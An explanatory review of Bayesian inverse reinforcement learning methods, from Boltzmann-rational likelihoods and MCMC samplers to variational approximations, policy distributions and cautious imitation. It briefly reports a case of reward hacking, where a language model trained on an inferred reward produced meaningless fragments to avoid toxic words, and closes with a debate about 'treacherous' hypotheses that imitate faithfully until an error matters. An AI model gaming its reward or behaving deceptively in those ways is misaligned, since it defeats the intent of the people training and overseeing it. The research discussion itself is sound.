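Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer the reward and the policy together. They draw a reward from one prior and then a policy from a second prior that depends on the reward. In their main version, the policy is Boltzmann-rational and the second prior is a gamma distribution over β. If, in a small example, β is instead either 0.5 or 2 with equal prior probability, then after the three actions the time hypothesis has a probability of 43 per cent and β = 0.5 has a probability of 68 per cent.

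This makes it possible to learn from a poor demonstrator and then do better. A driver who cares about time and has β = 0.5 averages 8.9 minutes per trip. A learner who matches that driver's average mileage also takes 8.9 minutes, but one who infers the preference can take the motorway every day and arrive in 8 minutes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis likewise criticise maximum entropy for keeping the learner close to the demonstrator, which prevents it from doing much better as well as much worse.

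They tested the idea on random MDPs and on mazes where moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time. For each method, they computed the best policy for the estimated reward and measured its shortfall under the true reward, averaged over 100 runs. The joint method consistently beat the demonstrator, even a nearly optimal one. Three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The test favoured the joint method because the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational and the rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior.

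Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tried a version that infers the sequence of rewards the demonstrator received. It sometimes beat the demonstrator, but less consistently.

A second paper by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), calls the Boltzmann formula awkward and hard to justify. Their alternative starts with a prior over policies and updates it on the demonstrations without using rewards. They then put a prior on how far the expert falls short of optimal. For each policy and each permitted shortfall ε, they give weight only to rewards under which the policy comes within ε of optimal. On a five-state chain, with enough data for plain imitation to work well, this method consistently beat imitation, while their Boltzmann version converged slowly.

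However, the alternative loses some evidence. Every policy is optimal for a commuter who minds only distance, so that hypothesis passes the test at any ε. If the time and distance hypotheses start out equally probable, the time hypothesis can never become more probable than the distance hypothesis, even after a thousand trips on the motorway. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, those trips would be overwhelming evidence against indifference. The prior over rewards therefore matters more. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use non-negative rewards that sum to 1 in their experiments, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere.

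### Several experts

Suppose one driver always takes the motorway route and another always takes the back streets. If we pool equal numbers of their trips, the average trip has one motorway stretch. The maximum-entropy fit then has θ = 0 and gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3, including the direct route that neither driver takes.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf avoid pooling by giving each demonstration its own reward and β, drawn from unknown population distributions. The learner infers these distributions from all the demonstrations, so each demonstration affects the estimates for the others, but their rewards and β can still differ. For example, if most drivers in a town turn out to care about travel time, the learner needs less evidence from a new driver's trip to conclude that this driver does too.

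The experiments used random MDPs with up to 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The hierarchical method outperformed a version that assumed a single shared reward. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical method improved, while the shared-reward version slowly got worse.

Other methods sort demonstrations into groups with a common reward. Babes and colleagues did this in 2011 for a fixed number of groups. When the number is unknown, *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) and several earlier methods use a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new groups to form as data arrive. A demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to

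(number of demonstrations already in the group) × (likelihood under the group's reward),

and starts a new group with probability proportional to

α × (likelihood under a reward drawn from the prior),

where α controls how readily new groups form.

Suppose six trips belong to a group whose reward penalises time and three to a group whose reward penalises distance, with α = 1. A tenth trip goes by the back streets, and the reward drawn for a possible new group is (−2, −1), which penalises motorway miles. The three scores are 6 × 0.016 = 0.10 for the time group, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for the distance group and 1 × 0.865 = 0.87 for a new group. The trip starts a new group with probability 51 per cent.

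In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) apply this rule to experts on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. They alternate between reassigning demonstrations to groups and adjusting each group's reward. They say they use Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, but they compute its Q-values with the soft recursion, so they assume a different kind of expert than Ramachandran and Amir do.

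With ten demonstrations from each of two experts, the method found two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly. The baseline, a maximum-entropy model with only one group, could not have separated the experts. The learned weights were much less accurate than the sorting. After scaling to length 1, they were on average 1.355 away from the true weights, close to the 1.414 between two perpendicular vectors of that length.

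Three experts were harder to separate. The accuracy score, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for chance, was 0.58 on the standard grid and 0.48 on another. The standard grid had no blue objects, so the expert meant to seek them only avoided red ones and often moved like the others. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that experts can be separated only if their behaviour differs as well as their rewards.

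These groupings all assume that an expert keeps the same goal throughout a demonstration. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes a second line of work that divides each trajectory into segments with different rewards. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps one goal per demonstration, combines a maximum-entropy model for each goal with neural-network rewards, and infers the number of goals.

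### Earlier methods as peaks of a posterior

Choi and Kim show that several earlier IRL methods find maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates. They write the likelihood as proportional to exp(−β × penalty), where the penalty measures how badly a reward fits the demonstrations.

| Method | Penalty | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Expert's shortfall from the optimal policy | Uniform |
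| Maximum-margin planning | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | Learned policy's largest shortfall from the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Squared difference between the learned and observed policies | Uniform |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −ln(probability of the demonstrations) | Uniform |

The equivalence is useful but weak, because exponentiating any penalty gives a "likelihood". In this table, only the maximum-entropy penalty comes from a probability model of the demonstrations. For that method, β = 1 gives the ordinary likelihood, and the MAP estimate under a uniform prior is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

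It also means we can give maximum-entropy IRL a different prior. Choi and Kim did this on grids with 36 to 1,024 reward weights, using as the prior the Gaussian distribution that generated the true weights. The learned policy's shortfall from the expert shrank in all six settings, for example from 0.33 to 0.19 in the smallest.

We can also keep the whole posterior. For the driver who averages 1.4 motorway stretches over ten trips, maximum entropy gives θ = 0.64. With the same likelihood and a uniform prior, the posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a 5 per cent chance of θ being negative. The driver may therefore dislike motorways, a possibility we would miss if we kept only the peak.

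Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean because the posterior usually has several peaks, but Choi and Kim prefer the highest peak. Choi and Kim's counterexample to the mean is a row of five states with rewards of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, while the other returns to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. With a uniform prior, the best policy for the peak reward matches the expert's, while the best policy for the mean reward contradicts the demonstrations by returning to the left end from the first two states.

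Their grid experiments partly support this preference. With the correct Gaussian prior, policies from the peak had a smaller shortfall than policies from the mean in all four settings where they computed both estimates. With a uniform prior, policies from the peak had a smaller shortfall in three of the four, but the mean was closer to the true weights in all four.

Both estimates replace the posterior with a single reward, which also changes the forecasts. After the commuter's three actions, the most probable reward is distance, which gives a 50 per cent chance that the driver will next head for the junction. The mean reward, with weights of about (−1, −1.45), gives 71 per cent. Averaging the forecasts over both hypotheses gives 67 per cent.

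## How is the posterior computed, and how accurate are the approximations?

We can compute the posterior by hand when there are only two candidate rewards for the commute. If the reward of every state is unknown, there are infinitely many candidates, and computing the likelihood of each one requires solving an MDP to find its optimal Q-values. Trying 100 values for each of ten unknown rewards would mean solving 100¹⁰ MDPs. Researchers therefore either sample rewards from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it.

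### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. From the current reward R, the walk proposes a nearby reward R̃ and moves there with probability

min(1, P(R̃ | D) / P(R | D)).

P(D), the term in Bayes' rule that is hard to compute, cancels from this ratio. After the commuter's three actions, for example, the time hypothesis is 0.82 times as probable as the distance hypothesis. A walk between the two always accepts a move from time to distance, and accepts a move back 82 per cent of the time. In the long run, 45 per cent of its steps are at the time hypothesis, which matches that hypothesis's posterior probability.

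Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of reward vectors and saves work by remembering the optimal policy for the current reward.

1. Pick a starting reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Choose a neighbouring reward at random and compute the current policy's Q-values under it. This is cheap, because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, find the new optimal policy, starting from the old one. A few steps of improvement are usually enough.
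4. Accept or reject the new reward and its policy, then return to step 2.

In the commute example, where the reward is *a* for each motorway mile and *b* for each local mile, the optimal policy changes only when the walk crosses the line *a* = *b*.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows only as N², provided that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They say this is no real restriction because we can scale the rewards back up afterwards, but shrinking the rewards without changing β makes the assumed expert less reliable. With 100 states, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, all Q-values lie within 0.1 of zero, so an expert with two options picks the better one at most 55 per cent of the time. Raising β to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially, so the guarantee is weakest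 for reliable experts, whose choices are the most informative.

Step 3 is also slow in large problems. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training a deep network to find the Q-values for a single reward can take hours, and a sampler would have to do this thousands of times.

### ValueWalk

As with the soft Q-values in IQ-Learn, going from optimal Q-values back to rewards takes no planning, only one step of the Bellman equation:

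R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

Bajgar and colleagues use this in ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values instead of rewards. Suppose it proposes −8 for heading to the junction, −10 for the direct road, −4 for the motorway and −8 for the back streets. The reward for the road to the junction is then −8 − (−4) = −4. The other three roads end the trip, so their rewards equal their Q-values. The sampler computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards.

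A uniform distribution over Q-values does not correspond to a uniform distribution over rewards, so the exact method multiplies the prior by a determinant that corrects for the difference. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this determinant did not significantly change their samples. They also replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation, which lets the sampler use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves that are likely to be accepted.

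To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample. The effective sample count is lower when successive samples closely resemble each other.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
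| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and ValueWalk, which samples Q-values, was a further 24 times faster. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors on the smallest grid, where their samples were compared.

The posterior on the nine-state grid was far from Gaussian. The expert walked around an obstacle to a goal where the episode ended. The goal's true reward was 10, but the demonstrations were also consistent with a mildly negative reward, since an expert might go there to escape worse rewards elsewhere. The goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too, a dependence that separate distributions for each state would miss.

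For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes Q-values. On three standard control tasks, it came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the main faster alternative. Training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### AVRIL

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. We choose a family of simple distributions q, such as Gaussians, and look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising

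E_q[ln P(D | R)] − KL(q(R)‖P(R)),

known as the evidence lower bound. The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

The first term still needs the optimal Q-values for every reward that q considers possible. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) by training two networks together. One gives a mean and variance for each reward, and the other gives a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the objective is

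ln π(a | s) − KL(q(R(s, a))‖P(R(s, a))) + λ ln q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where π is the Boltzmann-rational policy for those Q-values. The last term ties the networks together by requiring q to give a high density to the reward that the Q-values imply.

This is also why AVRIL is overconfident. Many sets of Q-values could explain the demonstrations, and the true posterior over rewards covers all of them. AVRIL keeps only one set, which implies one reward for each step, and the last term pulls q towards that reward.

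If the implied reward at a step equals the prior mean, maximising the objective gives q a variance of 1 − λ times the prior variance. The variance collapses to zero if λ is 1 or more. In this case, the width of q depends on λ, which the user chooses, and not on the number of demonstrations.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar sensitivity on a nine-state grid. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was almost the same as the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight states.

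Chan and van der Schaar tested how well AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive-care records, and it was the most accurate of the methods compared. On a small grid, they also showed that its uncertainty was higher in places the expert rarely visited. They did not test calibration, which is whether events given a probability of 90 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time, so these results don't show whether the uncertainty was too high or too low. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations, and uses PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

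### QVIRL

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) keeps AVRIL's speed but fits a distribution over Q-values instead of a single set of them. A neural network estimates a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because the expert's choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, so demonstrations can determine a difference while leaving both values uncertain.

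The calculation needs two approximations. First, the Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler version uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean, which here would give mean 0 and variance 1.

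Second, the likelihood has to average the expert's choice probabilities over uncertain Q-values, which QVIRL does with a formula. With β = 1, the driver who minds time has an 88 per cent chance of heading for the junction, because the two Q-values at home differ by 2. If that difference is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 79 per cent.

QVIRL's objective also differs slightly from the evidence lower bound because it takes the logarithm of each action's average probability instead of averaging the logarithms. Maximising this objective may therefore not give the Gaussian closest to the posterior, so the approximation's accuracy has to be tested.

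### Calibration on 100 gridworlds

The main test used 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The learner was given five demonstrations of at most five steps each from an expert with β = 2, along with the transition probabilities, the value of β and the distribution that generated the rewards. ValueWalk provided 5,000 samples from each posterior as a reference. AVRIL had an advantage because its λ was tuned to match ValueWalk on ten other grids. The version of AVRIL tested also used the transition probabilities.

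| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 1.70 |

QVIRL's intervals are the right width on average, while AVRIL's are much too narrow. But a method can have good coverage without learning much. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so the prior's 90 per cent intervals, which don't depend on the demonstrations, would also contain the true values 90 per cent of the time.

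The density that each posterior assigns to the true rewards is a better measure of learning. Its average logarithm was −2.43 for ValueWalk, −2.44 for QVIRL and −7.57 for AVRIL. The prior's would be about −2.52, so even the best method learned little about most of the rewards from at most 25 steps on a grid of 64 states.

They were still enough to produce useful policies. Returns in the next table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward. A "mean" policy maximises the average return over the method's posterior, and a "risk-averse" policy maximises the average return over the worst 10 per cent of cases. The last column gives each policy's score on the worst 10 per cent of cases under ValueWalk's posterior.

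| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy comes within five points of ValueWalk's under the true reward. Its risk-averse policy scores four points lower and gains almost nothing in the worst cases, which suggests that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in its tails. The optimal policy does badly in the last column because it enters states that the demonstrations never reached, where the posterior allows for large negative rewards.

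In a smaller example, caution does change the decision. One square on the shortest path to the goal has an unknown reward. With that reward set to its posterior mean, going through the square has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around it has a Q-value of 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the unknown reward lowers the Q-value of going through to 2.7, so a cautious learner goes around.

### Larger tasks and new demonstrations

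QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from screen images. On two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each, it scored almost as well as IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of soft Q-values.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
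| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations. QVIRL avoids the other methods' extreme confidence, and its log-likelihoods are by far the best, but if they are averages per action, they are still poor. Guessing evenly among each game's six possible actions would score −1.79.

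No reference posterior exists for tasks this large, so the calibration result from the small grids may not hold for them. The version for large tasks also has a parameter that sets the weight of the prior relative to the demonstrations, which directly affects the width of the posterior.

On a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods matched it when given 15 demonstrations for the lander and three for driving. Each of these runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. On a graphics processor, Pong took about 90 minutes and Space Invaders about 7 hours.

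A learner can also use the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next. In one experiment on the random grids, each method could request up to 30 short demonstrations, choosing the starting states expected to reveal most about the reward. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On the lunar lander, QVIRL learned substantially faster when it chose starting states this way, or by targeting the risk of large losses, than when it chose them at random.

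QVIRL used the correct β in all these tests. In a separate experiment with wrong values of β, it performed best on small datasets when β implied a less reliable expert than the real one. With more data, using the correct β mattered more, and underestimating it slightly did less harm than overestimating it.

### Kernel-density Bayesian IRL

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid Q-values altogether. They estimate the likelihood from training tasks in which both the behaviour and the reward are known:

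P(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K(distance from (s, a) to (sⱼ, aⱼ)) K′(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(distance from R to Rⱼ).

Each K is a function that decreases with distance. For example, the formula estimates how likely an action is for a driver with weights (−1, −1.9) mainly from what drivers with weights near (−1, −2) did. The sampler never has to plan, but someone has to supply the training tasks.

They favor this method partly because a likelihood based on Q-values can produce "irrational" updates. In their example, observation x is less likely than observation y under a hypothesis, yet x leaves that hypothesis with a higher posterior probability.

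A less likely action can rationally be stronger evidence of what a driver cares about. In the commute example, a driver who cares about distance takes the direct road half the time and the back streets a quarter of the time. If the time and distance hypotheses start at even odds, seeing the driver take the direct road raises the probability of the distance hypothesis to 81 per cent, and seeing them take the back streets raises it to 94 per cent. The back streets are stronger evidence because a driver who cares about time would almost never take them. Bayes' rule is valid for any likelihood that is a proper probability, whether or not it comes from Q-values. The objection would apply to the Boltzmann formula only if we left out the normalizing sum over actions.

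The revised paper, *KD-BIRL*, makes the more practical argument that optimal Q-values are hard to learn from a few demonstrations, and that a model unable to represent them may never converge to the right likelihood. This matters when the transition probabilities are unknown, because otherwise the learner can compute the Q-values for any proposed reward without using the demonstrations.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that their posterior concentrates on the rewards equivalent to the true one as data accumulate. In experiments on grids and a simulated sepsis-treatment task, it did so with fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. The approach suits settings such as medicine, where clinical notes may record the goals of past treatments.

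The formula scores the states in a demonstration as well as the actions. If a new patient starts out sicker than those in the training data, the method may treat the difference as evidence about the doctor's goals. Using a likelihood for the actions alone avoids this.

### Objectives of language models

Several researchers have applied these methods to language models to infer the objectives the models learned in training. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL to this setting. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues use a simpler model and test whether its posterior can help check a language model's objective.

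They treat writing a reply as a single action, so its Q-value equals its reward and no planning is necessary. The reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a fixed language model computes from the text o. For each prompt, they take one reply o⁺ from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one reply o⁻ from the same model before that training. The likelihood is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))),

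which is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with α in place of β. They approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight in θ.

The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so Bou and colleagues could compare their results with the true objective. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply in 75.2 per cent of pairs, and for one with 8 billion, in 77.3 per cent. On a second task, where the training reward was for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

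Bou and colleagues then added the data in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior. They tracked the logarithm of the posterior's volume, expecting it to fall as ambiguity shrank and to rise if the data conflicted with the model. It fell to −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single round, but accuracy was about the same (75.2 and 76.0 per cent).

This measure cannot detect a conflict. With a logistic likelihood and independent Gaussians, the best fit in each round satisfies

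1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + a term that is never negative.

Every variance therefore shrinks in every round, even if the preference labels are random.

The independence assumption also understates uncertainty about the weights. If two features always change together, the data determine only the sum of their weights. As data accumulate, the true posterior variance of each weight levels off at about half its prior value, but the independent approximation shrinks both variances toward zero.

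Another test compared how well different signals identified replies to prompts with irrelevant keywords added. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, its mean 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier less than 0.6. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of how unusual a text's features were.

That correlation follows largely from the formula. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)², which is a weighted distance from the average training text. The variance is useful for flagging unusual text, but a simple distance measure might have worked as well, and Bou and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

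Finally, they trained the original model with the posterior mean as the reward. The posterior from the first round of data led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the posteriors from rounds two to five, the replies were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

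This is good evidence that the later estimates are useful for training, but it tests a single reward vector, not the spread of the posterior. The inferred reward also describes only the difference between two versions of a model. Any aim that both versions share, such as writing grammatical sentences, has no consistent effect on the comparison, so the method could miss it.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive, and that they tested only small and medium-sized models, using a classifier instead of human judgements. For a model whose objective is really unknown, there would be no true reward to compare with the inferred reward.

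## What does a distribution over whole policies capture that a single policy misses?

A single stochastic policy draws each action independently given the state, so past departures from the usual action don't help to predict future ones. A distribution over policies lets an observer recognise a habit, because each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies that could have produced it.

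### Recognising a habit

Suppose half the people who cross a square go left around the fountain 90 per cent of the time, and the other half go right 90 per cent of the time. We watch one person without knowing which habit they have. Each time they go left, the odds that they have the left habit grow by a factor of 9.

| Lefts in a row so far | Probability of the left habit | Forecast of another left | Forecast from a single averaged policy |
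|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The averaged policy is correct about the first crossing and about the overall share of lefts in the population, but it gives five lefts in a row a probability of 3 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

A posterior over rewards also implies a distribution over policies, but it cannot capture every habit. If both ways round the fountain are equally good under every reward the learner considers, each of those rewards implies a 50% chance of going left, however often the person does so.

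### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that people choose a whole policy in the way that the Boltzmann-rational expert chooses an action. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, then

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)).

This formula also follows from maximum entropy. Let μ be a base distribution that describes which policies are plausible before we consider the reward, and let p(π) be a density relative to μ. The problem is to

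maximise −∫ p(π) ln p(π) dμ, subject to ∫ p(π) J(π) dμ = J̄ and ∫ p(π) dμ = 1.

Solving this in the same way as for paths gives the formula above, with β as the multiplier for the average return J̄.

We need the base distribution because policies form a continuum, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how we measure that quantity. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state independently from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter α. With α = 1, every mixture of actions is equally plausible. A smaller α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

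Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. In a similar numerical example, the driver who minds time has β = 1 and only two open routes, the 8-minute motorway route and the 10-minute direct route. The driver takes the direct route four days in a row.

| Model | Chance of the direct route on day 1 | Chance on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single Boltzmann policy | 12% | 12% |
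| Distribution over policies, α = 1 | 34% | 79% |
| Distribution over policies, α = 0.2 | 20% | 93% |

The first column shows that β means different things in the two kinds of model. For the same β, the expected number of slow trips at the start is higher under the distribution over policies than under the single policy, because the distribution includes many mediocre policies.

The exact formula connects different states only through the return. Under this formula, someone who starts going right around an obstacle will probably keep going right, since turning back wastes time, but is no more likely to go right at a separate obstacle as a result. Laidlaw and Dragan also argue that people take similar actions in similar states. This claim goes beyond their formula, although the neural network they use to approximate the formula may add such connections.

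The network takes a state and a random vector z and outputs action probabilities. Fixing z gives one policy, and drawing z at random gives a distribution q over policies. Laidlaw and Dragan train the network to minimise KL(q‖p), which is equivalent to maximising

E_q[β J(π)] + H(q).

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the expected return. The entropy is too hard to compute directly, but it equals a constant minus the KL divergence of q from the base distribution. A second network estimates that divergence by learning to predict whether a policy was drawn from q or from the base distribution, using ten states and actions at a time.

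Observed actions then update the distribution over z. Laidlaw and Dragan tried approximating this posterior with independent Gaussians, but they predicted people's actions better with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They sampled 50,000 policies, generated one trajectory from each, and trained the transformer to predict each action from the earlier ones. Because the policy differs between trajectories, the transformer has to infer it from the earlier actions to predict well.

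### Predicting Overcooked players

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each recording lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, and the test covered three kitchen layouts. The reward was known, and β was 10. At lower values of β, the sampled policies earned almost no reward, presumably because poor policies vastly outnumber good ones.

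The single Boltzmann policy predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any layout. The distribution over policies did nearly as well as a network trained to copy other human players, even though it had no data on human play before each test recording began. In one recording from each layout, the player repeatedly made the same poor choice in the same situation. The distribution over policies adjusted to this pattern, while the single policy kept predicting a different action.

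Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and this complicates the result. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the single Boltzmann policy improved but still did worse than the other two models. A version with the base distribution alone and no reward seemed to do about as well as the full model until they removed the "stay" actions, and then it did poorly. Both parts of the model therefore matter, since the reward describes what players are trying to do and the updating captures how a particular player does it.

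Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play with policies drawn from each model. They tested these partners with a network that imitated people, for 1,000 episodes per arrangement of starting positions. Partners trained on the distribution over policies consistently outperformed those trained on the single Boltzmann policy. Giving them a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, which is surprising, because adapting to the other player should be the main benefit of a distribution over policies. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train.

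### Imitation that asks for help

The Boltzmann policy distribution requires a reward function, or at least a good estimate of one. Bayesian imitation needs no reward, because it starts from a prior over possible demonstrators. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use a finite or countable list of policies, each with a prior weight. The list could contain every program that runs within a time limit, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Their imitator learns while acting in a world that never resets, so a mistake may be permanent. At each step it follows this procedure:

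1. Update the weights using the actions that the demonstrator chose, ignoring those that the imitator chose.
2. Rank the policies by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. (This α is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.)
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to act.

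At the fountain, with α = 0.01, the imitator starts with both habits on its list. The lowest probability that either habit gives to going left is 0.1, and the same is true of going right, so the imitator asks for help 80 per cent of the time. Once the demonstrator has gone left three more times than right, the weight on the habit of going right is 1/730, and the imitator drops that habit. It then goes left 90 per cent of the time and never asks for help again. A demonstrator with the habit of going right has a 1 in 730 chance of misleading the imitator in this way, and the imitator would never discover the error.

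Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. At the fountain, that is 98 per cent. As long as the true policy stays on the list, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. In particular, it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. They also show that the imitator asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| actions, then

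E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client has four requirements, such as a Michelin star, and wants each one met on a third, two-thirds or all of their evenings out. With three possible frequencies for each of the 12 requirements, there are 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 per cent of the occasions when a client wanted a restaurant.

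The bound is far looser than these results. With the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, it allows the sum of θₜ³ to reach 2 × 10⁵⁰. The guarantee for rare events, which limits an event's probability under the imitator based on its probability under the demonstrator, is also weak. For 1,000 steps at the fountain with α = 0.01, this limit is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−49,000).

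The results also assume that the true demonstrator is on the original list and that α is well below w, which nobody knows in advance. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge both weaknesses.

Cohen also presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum, as michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the imitator may need to ask about N questions to find the correct one of N equally likely hypotheses, because the others can make the same predictions as it does until different critical moments. Cohen accepted this and added that the proven bound was even worse, but he expected most wrong hypotheses to fail much sooner on ordinary behaviour.

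Christiano replied that the dangerous hypotheses are the ones that predict well until an error would matter. The program for such a hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than the program for the real demonstrator. It would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight, and asking a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen expected the treacherous program to be longer, because it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. Neither could show which program would be shorter.

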